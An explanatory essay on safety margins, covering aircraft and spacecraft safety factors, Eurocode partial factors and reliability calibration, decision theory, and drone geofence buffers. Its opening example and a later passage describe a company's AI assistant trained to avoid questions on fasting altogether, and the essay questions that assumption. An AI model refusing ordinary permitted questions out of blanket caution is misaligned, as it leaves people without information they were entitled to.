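# Safety factors and buffer zones: margins around uncertain boundaries, from structures to vague norms

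## What a safety margin is and what it guards against

A safety margin is a distance that people deliberately keep between a system and a boundary it should not cross. Engineers build margins into beams and boilers, and drivers keep one behind the car in front. People keep margins for much the same reason everywhere. They don't know exactly where the boundary lies or how close the system is to it, and crossing it to find out would do too much damage.

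A builder choosing a timber beam expects the floor above to put at most 10 kilonewtons of load on it, about the weight of a small car, and picks a beam with an estimated breaking load of 20 kilonewtons.

A drone pilot wants to film a farm close to a British airport. Most UK airports have a flight restriction zone, which a drone may not enter without permission. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance page *Aerodromes, heliports and spaceports*, the zone is mainly a cylinder 2,000 feet high with a radius of 2 or 2.5 nautical miles, plus a strip a kilometre wide extending 5 kilometres from each end of a runway. The day is gusty, and the pilot decides to turn back 100 metres before the edge.

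A company instructs its AI assistant not to give harmful advice. A user asks the assistant how to fast for five days. Some answers would be harmless, and some could put a person in hospital. The company does not want users to be injured while it learns which answers are dangerous, so it has trained the assistant to stay well clear of the topic.

In each case, someone wants to stay on the right side of a *boundary*, the line between acceptable and unacceptable states, loads or actions. A *safety factor* is a margin expressed as a ratio, the load a system can bear divided by the load its designers expect. The beam has a safety factor of 2. A *buffer* is a margin expressed as a distance or zone, such as the pilot's 100 metres. The assistant's margin is harder to classify, because the assistant keeps away from something but nobody has supplied a unit for measuring how far.

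### Ratios and distances

Usage of "safety margin" varies. In *Safe Design*, a philosopher's account of how engineers make things safe, Hansson (2006) reserves the term for additive margins, such as the minimum distance between aircraft. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) allows the margin to be either a difference or a ratio. The wider usage is more convenient because it leaves "factor" for the ratio and "buffer" for the distance.

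For one beam under one load, a factor and a fixed surplus can describe the same margin. A beam with a strength of 20 kilonewtons under a load of 10 has a factor of 2, or a surplus of 10 kilonewtons. The two forms give different results when a rule has to cover many beams. Under a load of 100 kilonewtons, a factor of 2 gives a surplus of 100, while a fixed surplus of 10 is only a tenth of the load. Choosing a form therefore means making an assumption about how errors grow. If timber turns out ten per cent weaker than the tables, the shortfall is larger in a larger beam, and a margin set as a ratio grows with it. A fixed distance suits a drone's satellite receiver, because an error of five metres stays the same whether the drone has flown a hundred metres or three kilometres.

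A ratio also needs a scale with a real zero, as load has. Ratios of Celsius temperatures have no physical meaning because zero on that scale is not a real zero. If the metal cladding of a nuclear fuel rod is at 600°C and its limit is 1,200°C, the limit in kelvin is only about 1.7 times the actual temperature.

Working rules often combine fixed buffers with ratios. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires air traffic controllers using a single ordinary radar to keep aircraft 3 miles apart within 40 miles of the antenna and 5 miles apart beyond that. The buffer is larger farther out because the same error in bearing covers more ground there, which makes the likely error in position larger. The CAA's *The Drone and Model Aircraft Code* (2026) sets a fixed buffer of 50 metres between most drones and uninvolved people. Above a height of 50 metres, it switches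 to a one-to-one ratio, so a drone 80 metres up should stay 80 metres away horizontally.

### What can be unknown

A safety margin may have to allow for uncertainty about where the boundary lies, where the system is, or how quickly the system can stop or turn back.

For the beam, the main uncertainty is the boundary, which is the load at which it breaks. The builder can weigh the furniture, but each piece of timber has its own knots and grain, so the builder can't be sure of its breaking load without breaking it.

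The drone pilot has a different problem. The law fixes the edge of the restriction zone exactly, and what the pilot lacks is an exact position: a smartphone's satellite receiver is typically good to about five metres under open sky and does worse near buildings. (The pilot can be wrong about the edge as well. The CAA warns that the airspace data in a drone's built-in software may be out of date.)

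The same code has an example of a margin that depends on the ability to stop. A pilot with the right certificate, flying a drone of the class called UK2, must stay at least 30 metres from uninvolved people, but may come as close as 5 metres in low-speed mode. The distance is shorter because a slow drone needs less room to stop; the people are just as vulnerable, and the drone's position is just as uncertain. The code generally advises pilots who fly fast to keep further away, to have "more time to react".

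Often several of these are unknown at once. The IAEA acknowledges that in many cases nobody knows precisely either the limiting value or the actual one, so analysts instead use the gap between the regulator's acceptance criterion and the value their computer model gives for the plant. If the calculated cladding temperature reaches 1,200°C, that gap is zero, but the reactor has not necessarily reached its real limit. That limit is the point where the fuel rods lose a shape that coolant can still cool, and the regulator sets the criterion some way short of it. The edge of the airport zone is also set back from the danger, so a drone one metre inside it is there illegally but is not about to hit an airliner. The boundary that one person keeps a margin from is often the outer edge of somebody else's margin, so a figure for the size of a margin means little until one knows which boundary it is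 measured to.

The term also appears in AI regulation. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), companies that sign must include a safety margin when they judge whether a model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable systems, are acceptable. The margin must allow for gains in capability after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that someone gets around. All three concern the model's level of capability or risk and whether its developer can keep it at that level. The Code leaves each company to define and justify the level it considers unacceptable, and doesn't specify a number for the margin.

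### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists call a decision one under *risk* when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as at a roulette table, and one under *uncertainty* when they are unknown or known too loosely to be of much use, as in Hansson's example of choosing between two dinner parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds an intermediate case, in which the chance of rain is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.4. Uncertainty also includes outcomes that nobody has thought of.

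Hansson argues that, strictly speaking, only dice, coins and roulette wheels give known probabilities, and only if we assume they are fair. Anyone else who decides "under risk" has chosen to treat an estimate as if it were known. This is often sensible, as when a manufacturer with long records on a valve can estimate its failure rate fairly well, at least for the conditions the records cover. But people react to new designs. Drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and it is hard to see how an engineer could have justified any particular probability for that beforehand.

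Hansson concludes that safe design requires more than minimizing calculated risk. Of the five sources of failure that he wants safety factors to cover, only unexpected loads and poor materials can readily be treated statistically, and even for these, data are scarce for the extreme values that matter most. The other three are errors in the theory or in people's use of it, and a calculation that contains such errors cannot very well correct for them.

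Hansson illustrates this with a ship whose builder argues convincingly that it will not sink. In the risk analysis, the probability of sinking is extremely low, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a sinking without them would be a disaster.

A defender of the calculation can reply that it should include the chance of a mistake. For example, an analysis might put the chance of sinking on a voyage at one in ten million. If there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis is badly wrong, and the true chance of sinking would then be one in a thousand, the possible mistake contributes one chance in a million. That is ten times the calculated risk, which strengthens the case for lifeboats. This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, but the two figures for the mistake have no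 evidence behind them and now decide the result, which is roughly Hansson's complaint. Hansson, however, does not say when to stop adding protection, given that any calculation may be wrong and a ship can always carry more lifeboats.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves, but that in most applications it cannot provide an objective probability of failure. They regard safety factors as indispensable for dangers that cannot be assigned a meaningful probability.

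### Margins among other ways of making things safe

Safety factors are one of four practices that Hansson finds in general use across engineering. *Inherently safe design* removes the hazard, as when a builder uses fireproof material instead of using flammable material and keeping it cool. *Negative feedback* shuts a system down when something goes wrong, as the dead man's handle stops a train whose driver has fallen asleep. *Multiple independent barriers* stand one behind another. Swedish plans for nuclear waste put it in a copper canister, surround the canister with clay and bury both in deep rock, so that if the copper fails for an unforeseen reason, the clay may still hold. It is difficult to make barriers independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one in a thousand chance of failure. A single fire could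 destroy all three, so the chance of losing them all is higher than one in a billion.

In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them under four headings, including "safety reserves".

These practices can partly substitute for one another. A British pilot whose drone weighs less than 250 grams may fly it within 50 metres of people, and even over them, but never over a crowd. A light drone can still hurt someone, but it will usually do less damage, so its inherent safety allows a smaller buffer. Some margins also depend on feedback. The beam's spare strength works without anyone monitoring it, but the drone pilot's 100 metres only provide time to react, which helps only if someone notices that the drone is drifting and turns it round.

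### Safe enough

In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) ask what sort of rule a safety factor belongs to. Their everyday example is the three-second rule, under which a highway driver stays at least three seconds behind the car ahead. They count the three seconds as a safety factor, although the rule sets a buffer in time. The corresponding distance increases with speed, from 45 metres at 15 metres per second to 90 metres at 30 metres per second.

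Classical decision theory has a different recipe. For each available action A, list the possible outcomes oᵢ, multiply the probability of each by its value, and add up:

EV(A) = Σ Pr_A(oᵢ) · V(oᵢ)

The rational action is the one with the highest expected value, but a driver has no good figures for the probabilities and no agreed way to weigh time saved against injuries. Doing the calculation while driving would also be dangerous. Clausen and Cantwell therefore treat safety factor rules as *decision methods*, which are procedures for making a choice, rather than *criteria of rightness*, which state what makes a choice correct. A driver can believe that the right gap is the one that maximises expected value and still use the three-second rule to set it.

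In their reconstruction, the rule is set at three seconds because 2.9999 would be awkward to use, two would leave too little time for people with slow reactions, and four is unnecessary when three is safe enough. That last reason replaces maximising with *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that meets a set standard. They take seriously the well-known objection that it seems irrational to pass over an available option that is better, all things considered. Their most promising suggestion is to apply the standard to one thing at a time. Once a drug is safe enough, its makers can stop looking for a safer one and work on making it cheaper. This helps most where health and money are hard to compare.

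Rough arithmetic shows how much accuracy the rule gives up for simplicity. Suppose the car ahead stops instantly, and the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second the driver needs about 31 metres, and the rule gives 45. At 30 metres per second the driver needs about 94 metres, and the rule gives 90. The rule is therefore generous in slower traffic and slightly short on a fast road. A more accurate rule would include the square of the speed, and hardly anyone would use it. Clausen and Cantwell accept this loss of accuracy, but they add that where the data are poor, such rules are educated guesses by people who have to give some answer, so any verdict of "sufficiently safe" is provisional.

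Clausen and Cantwell's paper also states an assumption that every kind of margin depends on. In toxicology, regulators set a limit for humans by dividing a dose that caused no observable harm in animals by a safety factor. (Engineers have a similar practice, but Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, found no sign that the two fields had ever exchanged ideas about it.) Inferring that every dose below the limit is acceptable requires assuming that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause the harmful response than a larger one. Clausen and Cantwell call this a *monotonicity assumption*. In general form, where d is the distance from the boundary on the acceptable side, the assumption is that whenever d₂ is greater than d₁, the probability of harm at d₂ is no higher than at d₁.

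A safety margin assumes that a larger margin never increases the danger. This seems obvious for a beam under a given load, but toxicologists dispute it for doses, as a footnote in the paper acknowledges. The company with the cautious assistant also relies on it, by assuming that a person who asks how to fast is never in more danger with no answer than with a careful one.

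## Safety factors in structures

Engineers have used numerical safety factors since about the middle of the nineteenth century. According to Hansson, the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from a mechanics textbook that W. J. M. Rankine published in 1858, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to sustain about five times his weight. Extra strength adds weight that an aircraft has to lift, so aircraft designers have had more reason than most to look for the smallest factor that is still safe.

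### How aircraft came to 1.5

In the 1920s the US Army gave each type of aircraft a design *load factor*, the multiple of its own weight that the structure had to bear without breaking. Engineers assumed a safety factor of about 2, but no rule kept pilots to half the breaking load. Muller and Schmid (1978) report in *Factor of Safety*, a history of US Air Force practice, that the army measured a load of 7.8 times the aircraft's weight in a 1924 test, when James Doolittle pulled up sharply at 162.5 miles per hour. The design load factor was 8.5, so the real safety factor on that flight was 1.09. The army raised the design load factor for pursuit aircraft to 12, but by 1930 the PW-9, a pursuit aircraft, had reached 9 times its weight, which left a safety factor of 1.33.

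Two reports also disagreed about the PW-9 tests, which showed tail loads of about two-thirds of the design loads. One assumed that aircraft needed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads should be raised. The other assumed that 1.5 was the norm and found that the measurements fitted it. Muller and Schmid say that nobody could have established either value statistically.

The Air Corps, the army's air arm at the time, first required a factor of 1.5 in 1930, and only for tails. Designers had to calculate the tail load needed to balance the aircraft and add 50%. Wider use of the factor came from flight experience. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification of 1936, later recalled that aircraft were using two-thirds or more of their ultimate load factors without harm to their structures. Two-thirds is 1 divided by 1.5, so the factor matched how pilots were already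 flying.

In March 1934 the Air Corps formally required a safety factor of 1.5 for the whole airframe, and US civil rules adopted it the same year. The requirement came with a flight envelope, a diagram of the speeds and accelerations that a pilot must not exceed. The largest load expected inside the envelope is the *limit load*, and 1.5 times that is the *ultimate load*. The structure has to bear the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load without breaking. US federal rules for airliners still require the same factor.

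The limit load was partly a choice. If the Air Corps had set it at the highest acceleration on record, it would have had to raise the ultimate load factor to 15.75, and it decided that this was not worth the added weight and lost performance. The limit load in this system is therefore the largest load that operators agree to allow, and some aircraft will exceed it.

In the NASA paper *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen argue that the factor of 1.5 has no single origin and evolved as people built aircraft, gathered flight data and saw that the ones with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely. They reject the popular story that it came from the aluminium alloy 24ST, which came into use in the 1930s. That alloy breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it begins to deform permanently, so a part on the verge of deforming at limit load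 would break at about 1.5 times that load. But the Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails when it began using the alloy, and other common materials had different ratios: about 1.3 for X-4130 steel, and 1.72 for sheets of the earlier aluminium alloy 17ST. Epstein had made a similar point, that if material properties had determined the factor, it would have been 1.7.

That is good evidence that a safety factor of 1.5 was enough for those aircraft, but much weaker evidence that 1.4 would have been too low, because hardly anyone had tried it.

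### The factor of 1.4

A 1959 specification set a factor of 1.25 for missiles, which carry no crew. The factor of 1.4 used for many spacecraft came from an Air Force study for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned spaceplane. Engineers considered whether 1.5 was suitable for the plane's large booster and chose 1.4 against breaking, with a separate factor of 1.1 against *yield*, the onset of permanent deformation. Zipay and colleagues stress that the engineers intended the two factors for that booster and intended them to be used together. NASA's programmes kept the 1.4 but let the yield factor fall to 1.0.

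In 1996 a working group of structural engineers from all the NASA centres used their consensus judgement to set a minimum ultimate factor of safety of 1.4 for metal structures on both crewed and robotic missions. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, add that the standard raises the yield factor to 1.25 when engineers run the strength tests on the vehicle that will fly.

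In a simple model by Zipay and colleagues, loads follow a normal distribution centred on zero, limit load lies three standard deviations out, and every airframe breaks at exactly its ultimate load. With a safety factor of 1.5, a load has to reach 4.5 standard deviations to break the airframe, which has a probability of about 3.4 in a million. With a factor of 1.4, it has to reach 4.2, and the probability is about 13 in a million. Lowering the factor therefore roughly quadruples the risk and saves about 4% of structural weight. Zipay and colleagues warn that real reliability depends on much else. To limit the extra risk, NASA made it less likely that loads on the Shuttle would exceed the limit. It updated the ascent software on the day of launch, restricted how the vehicle could fly on re-entry, and used instruments to check its structural models against flight data.

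Early in the Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that a calculated safety factor of 2.0 was enough to certify modifications to Air Force payloads whose structures had already passed tests at ultimate load. Other programmes used 2.0 for some untested parts, and many engineers came to treat it as a general reason to skip testing. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable because a high factor can't make up for a misunderstanding of how the load travels through the structure. The requirements for NASA's later Constellation programme state that no factor makes structural testing unnecessary.

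### What the factor is meant to cover

Drawing on standard accounts of structural mechanics, Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors guard against. They include wrong theory and human error as well as high loads and poor materials, so the safety factor is a general reserve against whatever might go wrong.

The NASA paper gives a much shorter list of what the safety factor covers: loads above the design limit, deflections above limit load that could threaten the structure, and parts that are thinner than the analyst assumed but still within tolerance. According to the paper, the factor does not cover mistakes in the structural analysis, poor design, variation in materials or manufacturing errors. If the spare strength happens to save an aircraft with a misdrilled hole, the paper calls that serendipity.

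Loads sometimes exceed the design limit. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 flew into turbulence over Gotemba in Japan, met a gust well above that limit and broke up. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5 g, before the crew regained control. On the Space Shuttle's third flight, the wind changed after the last balloon measurement and slightly overloaded one spot on a wing but did not damage it.

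The NASA position is strongest on materials. Aerospace engineers don't use the average strength of an alloy in their calculations. They use a value that nearly all samples exceed, which already allows for variation in the metal, and then apply the factor of 1.5 as well. Zipay and colleagues also argue that the factor is older than computer models and so cannot be there to correct their errors. That is less convincing, because engineers in the 1930s made errors in their hand calculations, and some of them did count on the factor to cover these. The report that defended 1.5 with the PW-9 measurements described a 50% margin for imperfect materials, approximations in the analysis and a general lack of knowledge of the loads. In 1939 the head of the Air Corps' structures branch considered lowering the factor, but dropped the idea after being told that it was tied to many uncertainties, including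 fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of material. Hansson's broad reading therefore has good support as an account of the factor's history.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Spare strength resists an overload whether the load was too high, the metal too weak or the calculation wrong, so in a physical sense the factor does protect against all of them. But it can be used up only once. Suppose the stress in a part is 15% higher than the analyst calculated, and the metal is 15% weaker than specified. The remaining factor is 1.5 × 0.85 / 1.15, or about 1.11, and a gust 12% above limit load would break the part. If the analyst, the workshop and the pilot each excuse a lapse by pointing to the same 50%, they have counted it three times. The NASA rule is best understood as a way to prevent this by requiring each of them to work as if the reserve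 were not available to cover their own lapses.

The new edition of the European building rules likewise makes no allowance for gross human errors, according to a note quoted in *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the responsible committee. An annex instead recommends checks on design, workmanship and inspection.

### The same factor with different risks

A factor alone doesn't tell us how likely a structure is to fail. Let S be the load on a structure and R its strength, both uncertain. The structure fails when the difference

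M = R − S

is negative. If R and S are independent and follow normal distributions, M is normal too. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, since an error in either can reduce the gap. The *reliability index*, β, is the number of standard deviations between the mean of M and zero:

β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

where μ stands for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

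Take a mean load of 100 and a mean strength of 150, so that the ratio of the means is 1.5.

| Spread of load and strength | σ_S | σ_R | Standard deviation of M | β | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the mean | 10 | 15 | 18.0 | 2.77 | about 0.3% |
| 20% of the mean | 20 | 30 | 36.1 | 1.39 | about 8% |

Both structures have the same safety factor, but the second is about thirty times as likely to fail. To reach β = 3.8, a common target in Europe, the first would need a ratio of means of 1.77 and the second would need 4.5.

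This is why engineers rarely define a safety factor by averages. They start from *characteristic values*, which are already cautious. For a material such as timber or concrete, this is usually the strength that only 5% of samples fall below. For wind and snow, it is the load that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. At these percentages, the first structure in the example has a characteristic strength of 125 and a characteristic load of 121, a ratio of 1.04. The second has 101 and 141, a ratio of 0.71. Comparing characteristic values therefore shows that the second structure is weaker, which cannot be seen from the averages.

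### Partial factors

Older design codes used one coefficient for everything that was uncertain. The Eurocodes, a set of ten European standards for the design of buildings and other structures, divide the margin into *partial factors*, each of which applies to one source of uncertainty. For a structure with a permanent load G, such as its own weight, and a variable load Q, such as snow or people, the basic check is

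R_k / γ_M ≥ γ_G G_k + γ_Q Q_k

The subscript k marks characteristic values. γ_M is the material factor, γ_G is the factor for permanent loads (recommended value 1.35) and γ_Q is the factor for variable loads (recommended value 1.5). With a permanent load of 60 and a variable load of 40, the design load is 1.35 × 60 + 1.5 × 40 = 141. A steel beam with a material factor of 1.0 therefore needs a characteristic strength of 141, while a timber beam needs 183 because its material factor is 1.3, reflecting the greater variation in timber's strength.

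The Eurocodes' central target is β = 3.8 over 50 years, a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000, though national authorities may choose another. Code writers derive a factor from the target in two steps. The first is to find the combination of load and strength at which failure is most likely. In the example with the 10% spread, load and strength would probably meet at about 115, which is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean load and 2.3 standard deviations below the mean strength. Strength is further from its mean because it has the larger standard deviation. The second step is to simplify by fixing the shares in advance, at 0.7β for loads and 0.8β for strengths, so that a committee on snow does not need to know what a roof is made of.

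A permanent load whose spread is V then has a design value of (1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × V) times its mean. With a spread of 10%, this factor is 1.27, and a 5% allowance for inaccuracy in the load model raises it to 1.33, close to the Eurocodes' 1.35. With a spread of 5%, which is realistic for the weight of a concrete frame, the factor is only 1.19 with the same allowance, but the Eurocodes still use 1.35.

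Partial factors also involve the monotonicity assumption, because multiplying a load by more than 1 is cautious only when the load is harmful. When a beam extends past one of its supports, the weight of the overhanging end reduces the bending in the middle, so a designer who inflates that weight overstates the reduction. The Eurocodes therefore allow a factor of 1.0 for permanent loads with a favourable effect. Designers may instead apply one factor to the beam's whole weight, a shortcut that often makes little difference. But in one of Formichi's worked examples, where the overhang is 0.6 times the span, the calculated bending load in the middle is 68% higher when the overhang and the rest of the beam get separate factors. Formichi warns that the shortcut requires judgement and can be unsafe.

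### How even the protection is

If partial factors worked perfectly, every design that just satisfies the rules would have the same β. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) tests this on 810 design equations. The equations cover nine combinations of material and failure mode, from steel and timber beams to pile foundations, and combine permanent loads with wind, snow or imposed loads (people, furniture and stored goods) in different proportions. For each equation, the paper finds the smallest member that the rules permit and calculates its β from probability distributions for the loads, strengths and model errors. It gives common cases more weight, so concrete beams in bending count for 40% of the total.

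With load factors of 1.35 and 1.5 and the simplest of the code's three ways of combining loads, the weighted average reliability index was 3.74, close to the target. The individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Designs that all just meet the same rules can therefore have failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 300,000 over 50 years. The other two ways of combining loads gave more even results, with standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.37, but lower averages of 3.51 and 3.48.

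Much of the unevenness comes from using 1.5 for every variable load, although the load of people and furniture is easier to predict than the worst snowfall in 50 years. Köhler and colleagues looked for the set of load factors that minimises

Σ w_k (β_k − β_target)²

where w_k is the weight of each design case. The squared term penalises a design for being too strong as well as too weak. The result was 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for imposed loads. The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24, and most of what remained came from differences between materials, whose factors the authors had left alone. They consider the new figures preliminary. Under the existing factors, they argue, some structures contain material that adds little safety, while others fall short of the target.

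They also advise caution about the absolute values of β, which depend on the assumed distributions. They consider the spread between designs more reliable because it depends less on the particular assumptions. European countries have used these rules for about twenty years, and nobody has reported higher failure rates as a result, even in countries that chose the options with a lower calculated β.

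### What the new Eurocodes adopted

The second generation of the Eurocodes keeps the load factors of 1.35 and 1.5. StruSoft's *Second generation Eurocode changes in load combinations*, a software company's guide, shows both in the new load combinations, along with another factor that depends on the consequences of failure. Publication is well under way. A list from LNEC, Portugal's national civil engineering laboratory, dates the snow part to February 2025 and the wind part to March 2026.

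The committee knew about the recalibrated factors. Formichi quotes *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, the background report by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, which gives almost the same numbers and calls the change for variable loads a "drastic increase". The report lists three reasons for caution about such an increase: the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. It describes the existing factors as an acceptable compromise that meets the target on average.

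Later work has strengthened the first of these reasons. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023), in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, compared national maps of snow and wind loads with weather records. In Germany, the characteristic snow load calculated from the records was on average only 0.71 of the value on the map, and the wind pressure 0.83. German designers who multiply the map's snow load by 1.5 are therefore applying a factor of about 2.1 to the load calculated from the records. Much of the extra factor that the recalibration seemed to require was already in the maps.

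Formichi and colleagues repeated the optimisation with and without this hidden margin, using a different set of structures than Köhler and colleagues used. They also distinguished a map with the same proportional error everywhere from one whose error varies from place to place.

| Load | Eurocode factor | Recalibrated over 810 designs | German case, map error ignored | German case, varying map error | German case, uniform map error |
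|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 1.80 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.76 |
| Imposed | 1.5 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

The best snow factor drops from 2.52 to 1.80 as the assumption about the map changes. The optimum is flat, meaning that quite different sets of factors score almost equally well, so a small change in the probability models can change the best set greatly. The authors doubt that engineers would accept a factor as low as 1.10 for permanent loads. With the existing Eurocode factors, they calculated an average β of 3.82 ignoring the map error and 3.90 or 3.98 including it, all of which met the target.

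The journal version, *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025), concludes that the higher factors appear necessary only when analysts leave out the margin in the maps. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) also finds that average reliability is generally above the target, but it is uneven, with a large scatter and a non-negligible share of designs below the target. Separate factors for different loads are practicable, since fib Model Code 2020, an international model code for concrete, has them. *Investigating calibration potential of load partial factors in fib Model Code 2020* reports that they make reliability more even, though the factors for permanent loads could be improved. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, by Meinen and Steenbergen, suggests a milder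 change to the Eurocodes, with a lower factor for the self-weight of materials that vary little and slightly higher factors for wind and snow.

Hidden margins can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. Teichgraeber, Köhler and Straub (2021) point out that simple code models are often conservative. Replacing one with a more advanced model reduces uncertainty, which makes the structure more reliable, but also removes the hidden margin, which can make it less reliable. If the partial factors stay the same, a better calculation can lead to a weaker building. This is another form of the double-counting concern in the NASA work, because people had come to depend on an unlabelled margin.

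### Unknown tails

A failure probability of 7 in 100,000 depends on very rare loads and very weak pieces of material, and tests seldom include many of either. Hansson points to a problem known as *distribution arbitrariness*. There are often too few data on material strength to show whether, say, a gamma or a lognormal distribution fits better. The two distributions are almost identical in the middle, where most of the data lie, but can differ greatly in the tails.

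Köhler and colleagues give timber strength a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. A gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would look much the same in laboratory tests. The characteristic strength, which 5% of pieces fall below, is 70.8% of the mean under the lognormal and 69.5% under the gamma. But the chance of a piece having less than half the mean strength is about 1 in 3,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 840 under the gamma, and finding out which is closer to the truth would require breaking thousands of beams. A rule that combines the characteristic strength with a fixed factor gives nearly the same result under either distribution, because that strength lies in a range where data exist, but the calculated probability of failure can change several times over.

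Doorn and Hansson see probabilistic design and safety factors as complementary, and difficulties of this kind help explain why probabilistic design can't replace safety factors. More testing would at least reduce the doubt about the tails. But it would do little about Hansson's other worry, that a calculation may rest on a wrong theory of how the structure fails, because the tests would probably rest on the same theory.

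Advocates of calibration have several replies. They would keep safety factors, and Köhler and colleagues change only the numbers in the designer's simple check. They use β to compare designs, so it need not accurately predict how many buildings will collapse. A committee that declines to calculate still makes a judgement about uncertainty, because using a factor of 1.5 for both snow and furniture treats the two as equally uncertain. Slobbe (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, calls calibration the more coherent and principled way to derive partial factors, and suggests that researchers on the Eurocode committees for particular materials seldom use it because they find it too complex.

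A defender of the calculation can also reply to Hansson's lifeboat example that a probability can include doubt about the model. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that a Bayesian analysis, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, should in principle be able to deal with all the uncertainties involved. An engineer who finds the two timber distributions equally credible can average them and put the chance of a very weak piece at about 1 in 1,300. This works only for doubts that the engineer can list and weigh, which excludes failure mechanisms nobody has thought of. Vrouwenvelder acknowledges that present practice still relies on other protections, including quality assurance and design for *robustness*, a structure's ability to undergo an unforeseen event without damage out of proportion to the cause.

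The yardstick argument holds for comparisons between similar designs, but it is less reliable for comparing snow with self-weight. The assumed tails and the quality of the maps affect the results for snow much more, as the range from 1.80 to 2.52 shows. Calibration provides good grounds for setting the factors for permanent and variable loads further apart than 1.35 and 1.5, but weaker grounds for any exact pair of numbers. The overall level of safety used in calibration also comes largely from past practice. Köhler and colleagues aim to even out the differences in safety while keeping the present average. They consider that average acceptable for much the same reason the Air Corps gave in 1934, which is that people have used structures with these margins for years and few have failed.

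## Buffers around drone geofences

A *geofence* is a virtual perimeter that a vehicle must stay inside or outside. For a drone, it is usually a polygon on the map with a minimum and maximum height. A *keep-in* geofence encloses the airspace the drone may use, such as the air above the field it is surveying. A *keep-out* geofence surrounds airspace the drone must avoid, such as an airport's restriction zone. A single flight may have to respect many keep-out geofences.

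These lines are exact, so a buffer mainly has to allow for where the drone is and how far it will travel before it stops. (Aviation rules also contain looser duties, such as keeping "well clear" of other aircraft.)

### A buffer term by term

Suppose a drone flies straight at the fence at a speed v. Its buffer B has to cover the error in its measured position, the error in the map, the distance it flies in the time t before anyone or anything reacts, and the distance it needs to brake at a deceleration a:

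B = e_position + e_map + v·t + v²/2a

A drone flying at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, travels 10 metres before it starts braking and another 10 metres before it stops. With a position error of 3 metres and a map error of 1 metre, the buffer is 3 + 1 + 10 + 10 = 24 metres.

Only 4 of the 24 metres allow for errors, which may be close to zero on a given day. The drone will travel the other 20. A perfect satellite receiver would shorten the buffer by 3 metres, while slowing to 5 metres per second would shorten it by 12.5. The table shows the total under different conditions, always including the same 4 metres for errors.

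| Situation | Reaction | Braking or falling | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s in still air | 10 m | 10 m | 24 m |
| 5 m/s in still air | 5 m | 2.5 m | 11.5 m |
| 20 m/s in still air | 20 m | 40 m | 64 m |
| 10 m/s through the air, tailwind of 5 m/s | 15 m | 22.5 m | 41.5 m |
| 10 m/s through the air, headwind of 5 m/s | 5 m | 2.5 m | 11.5 m |
| 10 m/s, one motor dead, braking halved | 10 m | 20 m | 34 m |
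| 10 m/s, all power lost 30 m up, just as braking should start | 10 m | about 25 m | about 39 m |

The tailwind figure is slightly optimistic because it assumes the drone brakes as well as it does in still air. Once the drone is moving slower than the wind, the wind pushes it towards the fence.

A drone with six or eight rotors can often keep flying after losing one, though with less thrust to spare for braking. If it loses all power, the buffer it needs depends on its height as well as its speed. Without air resistance, a fall takes about 2.5 seconds from 30 metres and about 5 seconds from 120 metres, and the longer fall would raise the buffer from 39 to about 63 metres.

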